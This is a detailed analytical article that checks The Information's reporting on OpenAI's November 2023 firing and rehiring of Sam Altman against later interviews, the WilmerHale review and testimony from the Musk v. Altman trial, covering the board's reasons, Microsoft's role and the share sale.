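# The Information's reporting on the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis, checked against later records

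## OpenAI's board, The Information and the record of the five days

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023 its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, without warning. Investors lobbied the board to reverse the decision, nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return.

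The Information, a subscription news outlet, first reported much of what the public learned that week about events inside the company, relying mostly on unnamed sources. Outsiders had little to check its reporting against at the time. Since then, a law firm has investigated the firing, former directors have given interviews, and several participants have testified under oath in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders.

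### How a charity could fire the head of a company

In 2023, a charity called OpenAI, Inc. controlled the business that sold ChatGPT and took investors' money. The board's announcement, as Search Engine Journal reproduced it, called the charity the “overall governing body for all OpenAI activities”. The charity's directors could dismiss the chief executive of the business and had no duty to make anyone a return. Keach Hagey and colleagues, in a passage collected in the blog round-up *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), wrote that the board's sole purpose was to ensure the company developed AI for humanity's benefit, “even if that means wiping out its investors”.

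Microsoft was the investor with the most to lose. It had put in $13 billion, according to Fortune (2023), and supplied much of OpenAI's computing power. This gave it plenty of leverage, but it had no seat on the board, as The Information pointed out on 19 November, and so no vote. An investor of that size would normally expect a director of its own, or at least a say in who runs the company. The Information had reported in July 2023 that Altman held no equity in OpenAI, so he had no shares to fall back on either.

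Six people sat on the board. Three of them worked at OpenAI:

- Sam Altman, chief executive
- Greg Brockman, president and chair of the board
- Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist

The other three were the independent directors, meaning that OpenAI did not employ them:

- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Helen Toner, a director at a policy research organisation in Washington

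Sutskever and the three independent directors fired Altman. They were a majority of the six-member board, so they didn't need the votes of Altman or Brockman. Brockman wrote on X that he had no part in the meeting, although he was the chair, a detail the Deccan Herald included in a report on the tensions behind the firing. Accounts of the week are often unclear about who fired Altman. Even Efrati's *Sam Altman to Return as OpenAI CEO*, The Information's email on his return, attributes the firing to a “six-person board”, although Altman was one of the six and Brockman learned of it too late to object.

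Altman learned he had been fired on a video call at about noon on the Friday. The Japan Times (2023) reported that he logged in from a Las Vegas hotel expecting to talk to Sutskever, and saw the three independent directors there as well. The board announced the decision publicly within about an hour. It wrote that, after a “deliberative review process”, it had concluded that Altman was “not consistently candid in his communications with the board”. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would be interim chief executive. Brockman would lose the chair but keep his job, though he resigned later that day.

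The board gave no example of what Altman had failed to be candid about, as Fortune (2023) noted at the time. Nearly everything that reporters wrote over the next five days about the reasons for the firing was an attempt to supply the missing explanation. The Information's first item ran at 1:00 pm Pacific time under the headline “OpenAI Ousts Sam Altman for Misleading Board”. That is a natural reading of the announcement, but it says slightly more than the board had said. A chief executive can fall short of candour by leaving things out, and “misleading” suggests something more deliberate.

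### The Information and its reporters

The Information covers the technology business for paying readers. It mainly publishes scoops about deals, resignations and internal plans, which it labels “Exclusive”, along with newsletters, organisation charts and databases of companies. Before the crisis, it had run a long profile of D'Angelo in June 2023 and an exclusive on Altman's complicated personal investments a month later.

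Amir Efrati and Jon Victor were among The Information's reporters on artificial intelligence. In May 2023 they wrote with Kate Clark and Erin Woo about Google's investment in Runway, a startup that generates video from text. In July Efrati wrote with Aaron Holmes and Anissa Gardizy about the chip maker Nvidia and the small cloud companies it was helping. Those six people, with Stephanie Palazzolo, wrote most of the bylined stories in the table below. Efrati's name is on most of the coverage, but he and Victor wrote only one of the listed stories without other reporters.

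Items marked “briefing” are short news posts that the outlet's briefings page lists with a time but no author. Times here are Pacific. Two rows rely on other outlets. Ben's Bites' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei about a potential merger* credits the merger story to Palazzolo, and TechCentral's *OpenAI board ‘approached Anthropic CEO about merger’* (2023) dates it to the Monday. The item in the last row appeared no later than a summary by Swastik (2023), in *Sam Altman agrees to internal investigation after return to OpenAI*.

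| Date | Headline | Byline |
|---|---|---|
| 17 Nov, 1:00 pm | OpenAI Ousts Sam Altman for Misleading Board | Briefing |
| 17 Nov, 1:42 pm | OpenAI Preps All-Hands Meeting For Employees After CEO Ouster | Briefing |
| 17 Nov | Interim OpenAI CEO: Microsoft Has ‘Utmost Confidence’ in Startup Following Altman Departure | Woo, Gardizy, Holmes and Efrati |
| 17 Nov, 7:13 pm | OpenAI Leaders Split on AI ‘Safety’ Before Ousting Altman | Briefing |
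| 17 Nov | Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI ‘Safety’ | Victor, Palazzolo, Gardizy and Efrati |
| 17 Nov, 9:30 pm | OpenAI Board Fired Altman Minutes Before Public Statement, Brockman Says | Briefing |
| Night of 17–18 Nov | Three Senior OpenAI Researchers Resign as Crisis Deepens | Victor and Efrati |
| 18 Nov, 10:58 am | Altman Ouster Due to ‘Breakdown in Communication,’ Not ‘Malfeasance,’ Internal OpenAI Memo States | Briefing |
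| 18 Nov, 3:47 pm | OpenAI Investors Try to Get Altman Reinstated | Briefing |
| 18 Nov | OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing | Clark, Holmes and Victor |
| 19 Nov, night | Dozens of Staffers Quit OpenAI After Sutskever Says Altman Won’t Return | Efrati |
| 20 Nov, 12:17 am | Nadella Says Altman, Brockman, other OpenAI Employees to Join Microsoft | Briefing |
| 20 Nov, 6:49 am | OpenAI Staff Threaten To Quit Unless Board of Directors Resigns | Briefing |
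| 20 Nov, 9:33 am | OpenAI Investors Still Have Hope Altman Will Return if Board Resigns | Briefing |
| 20 Nov | OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic About Merger | Palazzolo |
| 21 Nov, late | Sam Altman to Return as OpenAI CEO | Efrati |
| By 22 Nov | Altman Agrees to Internal Investigation Upon Return to OpenAI | Efrati and colleagues |

Efrati and Victor also covered Brockman's resignation on the first Friday. The next day, The Information reported a memo in which Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI was “optimistic” about getting Altman back, according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI 'optimistic' it can bring back Sam Altman, Greg Brockman* (2023).

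Most of the full texts are behind the paywall, so the claims examined here come from the free opening paragraphs, the outlet's emails to readers and other outlets' summaries. The openings also differ slightly from what readers first saw. The outlet added updates to the stories on the share sale and the departing staff within hours, as events developed. An excerpt in *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* credits the first-night story on safety to three reporters, but by 21 November the byline included a fourth, Efrati.

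### What the sourcing can support

The best-documented passage in the early coverage is in that first-night story. Victor and his colleagues had a transcript of the Friday afternoon all-hands meeting, and reported from it that at least two employees had asked Sutskever whether the firing was a “coup” or a “hostile takeover”. The transcript leaves little doubt about the words. The Information then reported that, to some employees, the question implied that Sutskever may have felt Altman was commercialising the technology too fast. This account of Sutskever's views is much less certain, because it rests on what some listeners inferred from a colleague's question. They may have been right, but the transcript can't confirm it.

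The headlines for that evening are similarly inconsistent. The split over safety was among OpenAI's “leaders” in the briefing's headline, but among “employees” in the full story's. The difference matters a good deal when explaining a decision that four directors made.

A second kind of source is a statement to staff, relayed by people who heard it. Murati told employees on the Friday that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had expressed “utmost confidence” in OpenAI. Because the whole company was listening, a reporter could confirm her words with several people, but that would not establish whether Nadella and Scott had said this or meant it. Murati, a few hours into running a shaken company, had good reason to pass on good news. The same Information story also cites one “person with direct knowledge” as saying that OpenAI gave Microsoft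 only five to ten minutes' notice of the announcement. This is a claim about an event rather than a quotation, so records or other witnesses could show it to be wrong.

Most of the coverage relies on unnamed people with knowledge of the situation. Having several such sources makes a claim somewhat more reliable, but less than it seems to. "Several people" told The Information that three senior researchers had resigned, but the researchers had told associates, and the associates or their friends had told the reporters, so the accounts may all trace back to the same few conversations. This hardly matters for a resignation, since people who tell colleagues they have quit have nearly done so already. Weak sourcing matters more when a large claim relies on one person, as did The Information's report that dozens of staff had announced on the Sunday night that they were leaving.

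The Information's *OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic* also based the merger story on one person “with direct knowledge”. Two people briefed on the matter soon gave other reporters the same account, as TechCentral reported. Their account corroborates the story, provided the first source was not one of the two.

Forecasts should be assessed separately. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported on the Saturday that three former employees who had planned to sell shares no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price if it did. There is no reason to doubt that the three said so. By that night, The Information had updated the story to say that the sale now appeared safe. Such a report is fairly described as "overtaken" because it was accurate when published but events then reversed the forecast.

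Most of these stories need to be checked both for whether the person said it and for whether it was true. The Information could accurately report what a source said even if the source was mistaken, guessing or presenting events favorably. Internal memos are the clearest case. The Saturday memo on a "breakdown in communication" came from Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, and is firm evidence of what management told the staff. But Lightcap was not on the board, so evidence of the directors' reasons has to come from the directors.

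### The later records

Four bodies of later evidence bear on these claims, and each has its own slant.

Interviews with former directors appeared first. They are first-hand accounts, but they come from people with a decision to defend. Toner, for example, counted the firing a success because Altman was now “on notice that people are watching”, according to The Decoder's summary of her remarks.

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the law firm WilmerHale's review of the firing. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) put the review's finding of a “loss of trust” in the headline. The summary came from the company under review, and Good Morning America reported that the board announced its “full confidence” in Altman and Brockman at the same time.

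In 2025, Sutskever gave a deposition, which is sworn testimony that lawyers take before a trial. Of the four directors who voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, only he worked at the company, so his account is hard to replace, even two years later. Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* covered the testimony for The Information and returned to the merger approach that Palazzolo had reported during the crisis.

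The deposition was for Musk v. Altman, in which Musk accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission. The trial took place in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Sutskever, Brockman and Altman all gave evidence, and Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati and Toner to attack Altman's honesty, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. The case also made private messages from November 2023 public. These are often better evidence than testimony of who knew what and when, because they don't depend on memory, although lawyers on each side chose which ones to show.

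On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal, and no appeal ruling had been reported by early December 2026. The Decoder (2026) noted from the verdict form that the jurors answered only the questions about timing and did not decide the allegations. No court has therefore ruled on the witnesses' sworn accounts of November 2023.

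## 17 and 18 November: why the board fired Altman

On the Friday evening, Victor and his colleagues reported in The Information that the firing “followed internal arguments among employees” about whether OpenAI was developing its technology safely enough. Strictly, that describes only the order of events. The Information went further in a briefing the same evening, writing under the headline that the divisions “could explain why Altman departed abruptly”. At OpenAI, “safety” could mean anything from testing a product before release to keeping some future, far more capable system under human control.

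The story had a basis in the all-hands transcript. Sutskever, whose job included limiting the harm that OpenAI's systems might do to society, took the questions. When employees asked about a coup, he said it was not one. He told them the board was “doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit”, which was to make sure OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people in any subject) for everyone's benefit. *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* includes both answers. An employee who already thought OpenAI was rushing would hear the second as a safety argument. But a director who believed the chief executive was misleading the board could have said the same thing, since the board needs straight answers to protect the mission.

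The safety explanation mixes three claims that need different evidence:

- OpenAI's staff disagreed about safety.
- This disagreement caused the board to fire Altman.
- Some of Altman's alleged lack of candour concerned safety processes.

Staff very probably disagreed. Rosie Campbell, who was working on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified in 2026 that she had watched the company focus less on research and more on commercial products (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). It is much more doubtful that this disagreement influenced the directors, and the first evidence against it emerged the next morning.

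The Information's Saturday headline quoted the phrase "breakdown in communication" and the denial of "malfeasance" from Lightcap's memo to staff. *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* reproduces a passage by Ina Fried and Scott Rosenberg of Axios that quotes more of the sentence, in which Lightcap also ruled out "anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". OpenAI's management had thus explicitly denied that safety was a cause less than a day after The Information reported that it might have been, but the headline omitted this. Lightcap had customers to reassure, so his denial is limited evidence, but it should still have made the safety explanation seem less plausible than it did on Friday night.

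### The directors' reasons

A second denial came from Emmett Shear (2023), whom the board appointed interim chief executive that weekend. He wrote on X early on the Monday that he had checked the directors' reasoning before accepting the job. “The board did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety,” he wrote, and its reasoning was “completely different from that”. He added that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models. His account contradicts what some employees had inferred at the all-hands meeting, that the board fired Altman for selling the technology too fast.

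Shear had known the directors' side for only hours, and he too had nervous customers. But he had publicly favoured slowing AI development drastically, so it would have suited him if the board had fired Altman for going too fast. Still, his phrase “specific disagreement” leaves room for a general worry about safety, and he never said what the real reason was.

Other reporters were getting closer to the board's reasons. Eric Newcomer wrote that some directors felt they couldn't oversee the company because they couldn't believe what Altman told them. Kali Hays reported that Sutskever had given staff two explanations, supposedly from the board: that Altman had assigned the same project to two people, and that he had given two directors different opinions of the same employee. Staff found these explanations baffling, and on their own they are very weak grounds for firing anyone. They turned out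 to be parts of a longer complaint, in which they make more sense.

Toner described that complaint in a podcast interview in May 2024. She accused Altman of withholding or misstating information about the launch of ChatGPT, his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund and the company's safety processes. She also said that many employees had feared crossing Altman because they had seen him retaliate against others, according to *OpenAI Helen Toner explains why Sam Altman was fired*. If she was right about that, the staff's support for Altman is weaker evidence against the firing than it seemed at the time.

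By 2026 she had given the same account under oath. She testified that the directors had spoken of “a pattern of behavior”, “so no one single cause”. The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Newsday (2026). In her deposition, which jurors also saw on video, McCauley similarly said that the board had “buckets of concerns”: resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. She attributed repeated crises to Altman's behaviour and said that the directors had “real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us”.

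Toner and McCauley made the decision together and lost their seats over it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent witnesses. But their accounts match the board's original announcement, and they had little apparent reason to hide a safety motive. The nonprofit existed to make AI safe and beneficial, so it would have been easier to tell the public that Altman was endangering that mission than to defend a long list of management grievances.

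Safety enters McCauley's account indirectly. She testified that the directors increasingly doubted that the nonprofit was exercising meaningful oversight of the business, just as the stakes for safety “were going to get a lot higher”. On this view, the prospect of more dangerous systems made an untrustworthy chief executive harder to tolerate. That concern differs considerably from a dispute over how fast to release products.

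### The Sutskever memo and Murati's evidence

The first stories did not mention a document that contained much of the directors' case. Sutskever testified in a deposition on 1 October 2025 that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman. On its first page he accused Altman of “a consistent pattern of lying”, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever said that after earlier conversations, D'Angelo, or perhaps all three independent directors, had asked him to collect supporting screenshots. He wanted Altman fired. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would make the discussions “disappear”. He also wrote a memo about Brockman.

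He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He told the lawyers that "planning" was the wrong word, because it hadn't been feasible until several directors left the board. He had been waiting for a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

A sudden cause in November 2023, such as a row about safety, is less likely because Sutskever's vote was necessary and he had long wanted Altman removed. The new factor was a change in the board's membership. The other three directors could have had a more recent trigger, but Toner said their decision began when Sutskever came to them with his concerns.

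Most of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, who supplied a large part of the evidence against Altman. Her role is the largest gap in the early coverage. On the Friday, The Information presented her as the interim chief executive who was passing on Microsoft's “utmost confidence”. Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that, according to Toner's testimony, the concerns of Murati and Sutskever had materially advanced the board's own. On 16 November, the day before the announcement, the four directors signed the document that dismissed Altman and appointed Murati.

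Murati's complaints also dated back more than a year. In a document dated 30 September 2022, apparently shared with Altman, she blamed “constant panic” over projects, people and goals for “chaos and churn” at the company. She objected to shifting priorities and to hearing about his concerns from other people. In the deposition played at the trial, she stood by these criticisms and called her concerns “completely management related”. She had wanted Altman to lead clearly and to stop undermining her.

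Reporters probably missed Murati's role because their sources on the first night were largely employees, and Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested in telling her team" how much she had contributed to the decision. People who didn't know about Murati's complaints had to explain the firing by what they did know, which was that colleagues had been arguing about safety.

The memo has weaknesses as evidence. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever agreed that he had not checked Murati's information with the other people it concerned. He said that asking the people named in the memo “didn't occur to me”, and that he knew of no discussion among the directors about interviewing them. One passage claimed that Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with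 Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, has since denied that the firm fired Altman.

He told the lawyers that he had since learned “the critical importance of firsthand knowledge”, but that he had learned no facts that changed his view. The memo is therefore excellent evidence of what the directors had read when they voted, but much weaker evidence that Altman did everything in it.

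### False statements about safety reviews

One section of the memo concerned the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed new models before release. The section's heading accused Altman of lying to Murati about Jason Kwon's opinion. The model in question was GPT-4 Turbo, a version of the system behind ChatGPT. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a model to skip this review. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", Futurism reported.

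*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, describes a separate allegation about the winter of 2022. Altman told the board that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, but Toner later found that it had approved only one.

The third claim, that some of the alleged lack of candour concerned safety processes, has decent support. Murati directly witnessed the conversation she described, so her testimony is much stronger evidence than the rest of the memo. Sutskever adds little, because he conceded that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, put a stronger version to an expert witness, in which Altman released the model without any review, but only as a premise in a question.

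The expert, former law school dean David Schizer, replied that if the facts were as Molo described, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be perfectly safe. The evidence about safety reviews is therefore compatible with the denials by Lightcap and Shear, and with WilmerHale's later finding that concerns about product safety did not cause the firing. A false statement about a safety review is a reason to distrust the person who made it. The directors could fire Altman for that reason without thinking that any OpenAI product was dangerous or disagreeing with him about how carefully to proceed.

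It also explains how Murati could call her concerns purely managerial while describing an attempt to get round a safety check. She saw the attempt as another instance of Altman telling her something untrue. The Information's reporters were partly right on the first night to connect the firing with safety, but the dispute was about Altman's honesty.

### Kevin Scott's account and the three resignations

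Microsoft's Kevin Scott gave a rival explanation in an email to Nadella and other executives on Sunday 19 November 2023. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) identifies the email as a document from Musk v. Altman. Scott thought Sutskever had fallen out with Altman over two things.

One of Sutskever's grievances was about computing power. OpenAI's researchers and its product teams competed for staff and for GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and ChatGPT's success had drawn both towards products. The other grievance was "deeply personal", in Scott's words. Altman had promoted Jakub Pachocki, who used to work for Sutskever, and put him in charge of the main research on new models. Pachocki then made rapid progress on a problem that Sutskever had failed to solve for years. Scott believed that Sutskever had taken his grievances to inexperienced directors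 who were too ready to accept them.

The email is valuable because Scott wrote it within two days, for colleagues, without a lawsuit in mind. But he was guessing at the motives of people who had not consulted him, and he sided with Altman, defending his choices throughout. *Why Sam Altman was fired*, an article that reprints the email, presents Scott's account as a finding that the fight “was about who got the GPUs”, though Scott offered it only as “our best understanding”. His account also does not explain why Murati, who ran much of the product side, had been complaining about Altman since 2022.

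Sutskever's account supports Scott's point about Pachocki. In part of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of pitting Sutskever and Pachocki against each other. He also testified that Altman had told them conflicting things about how the company would be run. Both Scott and Sutskever thought the episode mattered, though Scott considered it a sound promotion that had bruised an ego, and Sutskever thought Altman had been dishonest.

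On the first night, Victor and Efrati reported in The Information that Pachocki had resigned, along with Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating AI's potential risks, and Szymon Sidor, a researcher who had been at OpenAI for seven years. According to the article, the departures showed “immense disappointment” at the firing and underscored “long-simmering divisions” about safety.

The resignations are well supported. Scott also recorded that Pachocki and “a handful of others” had resigned that night, after many researchers had contacted Altman and Brockman to express their loyalty. The evidence linking the resignations to safety is much weaker. If the board had fired Altman for being careless about risk, it would be odd for Madry, who led a risk team, to resign in protest. He may have had complicated views, and people on both sides of a safety dispute can dislike how a board behaves. Still,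 the simplest reading is that the three men left because they supported Altman. They all came back after his return, and in May 2024 Pachocki succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist.

One of The Information's sources said Microsoft got five to ten minutes' notice of the announcement. In his timeline, Scott wrote that Murati phoned him and Nadella ten to fifteen minutes before the directors spoke to Altman. The source seems to have been slightly wrong about the number but right that OpenAI's largest investor had almost no warning.

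### The breakthrough story

On 22 November, after OpenAI had agreed to Altman's return, The Information reported that the company had made a research breakthrough before the firing. Researchers had built a model called Q* (pronounced “Q-star”) that could solve mathematics problems it had not seen before, a task that was difficult for existing models. The problems were at grade-school level, but some researchers thought the ability might be a step towards AGI.

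Other outlets soon presented the discovery as a cause of the crisis. TechRadar's *OpenAI's reported 'superintelligence' breakthrough is so big it nearly destroyed the company* took The Information's article to mean that the discovery had caused at least the internal disruption. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) went further, drawing on its own reporting. Two unnamed people described a letter in which staff researchers had warned the board that the discovery could threaten humanity, and called the letter and the algorithm key developments before the firing. Palazzolo wrote in a newsletter for The Information the following week that her outlet's article had been “a tad more circumspect” than Reuters'.

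A person familiar with the matter almost immediately denied that research progress had played any part in the decision and said the board had never received such a letter, according to The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI has caused a stir* (2023). Reuters had two anonymous sources to The Verge's one, but that difference doesn't settle which account is right. The sworn accounts are better evidence, and in them Toner, McCauley and Sutskever all attributed the firing to Altman's conduct. Sutskever had wanted him removed long before that autumn.

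It is easier to believe that there had been some kind of advance. Three days before the story ran, Scott told colleagues in an email that Pachocki had made "truly stunning progress", which had sped up in recent weeks. He connected this progress with the firing because he thought Sutskever envied Pachocki, who had once worked under him. He did not mention a director being frightened by what the model could do.

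### Altman's answer

Altman told the jury on 12 May 2026 that he was “not trying to deceive the board”, and spoke of “misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust” (SiliconANGLE, 2026). His account is close to Lightcap's memo and not very far from the directors' account. Both sides agree that trust had collapsed, but they disagree about whether Altman meant to mislead anyone, which is hard to establish from screenshots.

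Altman also questioned the board's stated reason for firing him, that he had not been consistently candid. "I do have doubts that was the full reason," he said, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). He pointed out that "they asked me to come back the next morning". This is a fair criticism of the directors' resolve but weak evidence about their reasons. By that Saturday they were facing resignations and angry investors, and they could have wanted him back while believing everything in the memo.

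Sutskever had testified the day before. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that he again linked Altman's behaviour to safety, saying it was not conducive to a safe environment for developing AI. His concern, like McCauley's, was whether people could rely on Altman.

A month before the trial testimony, Altman had conceded more. The New Yorker had published an investigation that drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI executive who went on to run its rival Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quoted its description of “an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations”. Days later someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and he responded to both in a blog post. “I am not proud of being conflict averse,” he wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s weekend*. Yuliya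 Kotova reported for Oninvest that he also regretted how he had behaved in his conflict with the previous board.

Conflict aversion would explain much of the memo. Sutskever complained that Altman told him and Pachocki different things, and that years earlier Altman had neither accepted nor rejected Amodei's demand to run all of OpenAI's research. Someone who hates disappointing people might do both without intending to deceive. Conflict aversion explains Murati's testimony about the safety review less well, because whether the legal team had cleared the model is a yes-or-no question of fact.

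## 18 to 20 November: investors, Microsoft and the appointment of Emmett Shear

OpenAI's investors were trying to get Altman back while reporters were still working out why the board had fired him. By mid-afternoon on Saturday 18 November, The Information was reporting that talks about reinstating him were under way and that he was also discussing a new AI venture. The same day, Clark, Holmes and Victor reported that the firing had endangered a sale of employee shares, which gave many people at OpenAI a financial reason to side with Altman.

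### The $86 billion tender offer

OpenAI was private, so employees couldn't sell their shares on a stock exchange. Their best chance of getting cash for them was a tender offer, in which outside investors buy employees' shares at a set price. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was leading an offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. One person told The Information that the offer was in its final stages and could finish as soon as December. That weekend, *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023) called OpenAI a $29 billion startup, apparently using an older valuation. If so, staff were about to sell at roughly three times the earlier price.

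The $86 billion in the headline “OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale” was the value of the whole company. Investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and conceivably more, according to a later article by Maria Heeter and Kate Clark in The Information. If the whole billion had gone to the 750 or so employees who signed the staff letter, they would have received about $1.3 million each. The real average would have been lower, because former employees and other investors could sell too.

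The employee share sale had not closed, so the buyers could still offer less or walk away. Altman, Brockman and three senior researchers were already gone, and each further departure would make the shares harder to sell at the agreed price. Employees who hoped to sell, and existing investors with larger stakes, therefore had good reason to want Altman back quickly, before other staff started taking jobs elsewhere.

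None of this proves that people backed Altman for the money. Current and former employees were angry about the firing as well as worried about the sale, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Sam Altman Wont Return As OpenAI CEO*. Sutskever also held equity, and by the Monday he had changed sides. He testified in his deposition that on the Saturday after the firing he had not been concerned about losing his equity. But his lawyer told him not to reveal what it was worth, so his denial is hard to assess.

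The Saturday story went out of date more than once. The outlet reported in an update that night that the sale appeared safe, based on staff efforts to bring Altman back, but by Sunday night those efforts seemed to have failed. After Altman returned, Heeter and Clark reported that the sale was "back on track" and should close the following month. Ashton Kutcher's Sound Ventures had committed about $100 million before the firing, but the reporters could not learn whether it still planned to take part.

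The sale took longer than that. In February 2024 the New York Times reported that OpenAI had completed it at a valuation of $80 billion or more. The three former employees who had expected no sale, or a much worse one, were too pessimistic. Clark, Holmes and Victor were right that the sale was at risk on the Saturday, and Altman's return removed most of that risk.

### Microsoft's part in the talks

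Robison listed Microsoft, Thrive, Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global among the investors working to reinstate Altman. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and could also put financial pressure on the board, because it had reportedly paid only a fraction of the cash it had promised.

Microsoft was also under pressure. Its shares fell 1.7% on Friday 17 November, cutting its market value by nearly $47 billion, more than three times what it had invested in OpenAI. The Information reported early on Sunday 19 November that Third Point, a hedge fund with a large holding in Microsoft, had complained of “stunningly poor governance” at OpenAI.

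Nadella's testimony in May 2026 helps explain why Microsoft cared so much. He said Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it had diverted computing power from its own AI teams and taken on “a massive dependency on OpenAI”, GeekWire reported. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board had projected a $92 billion return on its $13 billion investment. If OpenAI had collapsed, Microsoft would have lost much of its AI strategy as well as the investment.

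On the Sunday, Holmes and Clark reported in *Microsoft Eyes Seat on OpenAI’s Revamped Board* that Microsoft was considering a role on the board if Altman returned. It could take a full seat or become an observer, who attends meetings but has no vote. Two people familiar with the talks told them that Nadella had been “personally assisting” Murati in the discussions. One of the two said Microsoft would consider investing in a new Altman company if he couldn't go back.

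The trial exhibits support the claim about Nadella. He and Murati exchanged texts between 17 and 20 November, although Field says Murati wrote most of them. Murati's texts with Altman are better evidence. Altman told her that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a “configuration”, presumably of directors, and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it didn't work. They had also said it was time to prepare a “plan b”. If Altman's account is correct, Nadella was assisting the interim chief executive and also joining Altman in rejecting the board's possible terms.

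In court Nadella described a smaller role. He said that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his views on possible new directors, and that the board could have ignored him. He was correct as far as voting rights went, but the board needed Microsoft's computers and the rest of its money, which made the company hard to ignore. GeekWire found in the unredacted messages that Microsoft executives held strong opinions about the candidates.

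On 29 November OpenAI announced that Microsoft would be a non-voting board observer, the weaker of the two roles that Holmes and Clark had named. The same day, Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company’s rivals*, relayed a newer report by The Information that neither Microsoft nor any other investor would get a seat on the enlarged board. Earlier, Fortune (2023) had written on the Sunday of the crisis that “someone from Microsoft” was in line to join a new board, and The Verge had reported after Altman's return that Microsoft wanted a seat.

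An observer probably would not have prevented the surprise of 17 November. Altman and Brockman were full directors, and the other four still planned the dismissal without them, so an observer at the formal meetings would probably have heard nothing either.

The arrangement lasted less than eight months. Microsoft gave up the role in July 2024, when competition regulators were examining its relationship with OpenAI, and Apple did not take up a similar position it had been expecting. Meyer (2024) welcomed the outcome in *It's for the best that Microsoft and Apple won't be observing OpenAI's board meetings*.

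### Sunday night

Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's San Francisco offices on Sunday 19 November to negotiate. Altman posted a photograph of himself holding a visitor's badge, captioned “first and last time i ever wear one of these”. Murati and other executives were pressing the board to take both men back and also wanted the directors to resign. Fortune described the demand for resignations as a key sticking point.

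That night The Information reported that Sutskever had told staff Altman would not return, and that Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, would be interim chief executive. Efrati then reported that dozens of employees had announced they were leaving. Minutes before the first of these stories, according to Robison, Bloomberg had reported that Murati was working to rehire Altman and Brockman. The texts released at the trial suggest that Bloomberg's report and The Information's first story were both right, though they must have seemed hard to reconcile that evening.

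Altman and Murati exchanged 78 messages over 14 hours. While Murati was in a meeting with the directors, Altman asked her whether things looked “directionally good or bad”, because Nadella and others were anxious. “Directionally very bad,” she replied. “Sam this is very bad.” The exchange is one of the few records of that meeting made while it was going on. Fortune (2026) reported that it became a popular internet joke during the trial.

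Altman asked to join, and Murati told him the directors didn't want him there. He offered to “just walk away” if it would help. She said they were convinced of their decision and had explained to her why they thought he couldn't be chief executive. He asked why, then, they had been “saying all weekend they wanted me back”, and she did not dispute that they had. She told him they wanted a new chief executive in place that night and that it would not be her. He asked who it was, and she called Shear a “rando twitch guy”.

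Field places the exchange at around 2:30am on the Monday, which can't be San Francisco time. Robison's article naming Shear is timestamped 11:55pm Eastern on the Sunday, or 8:55pm in San Francisco. By 12:17am The Information had reported that Altman was joining Microsoft. He is very unlikely to have been asking who the new chief executive was two hours later.

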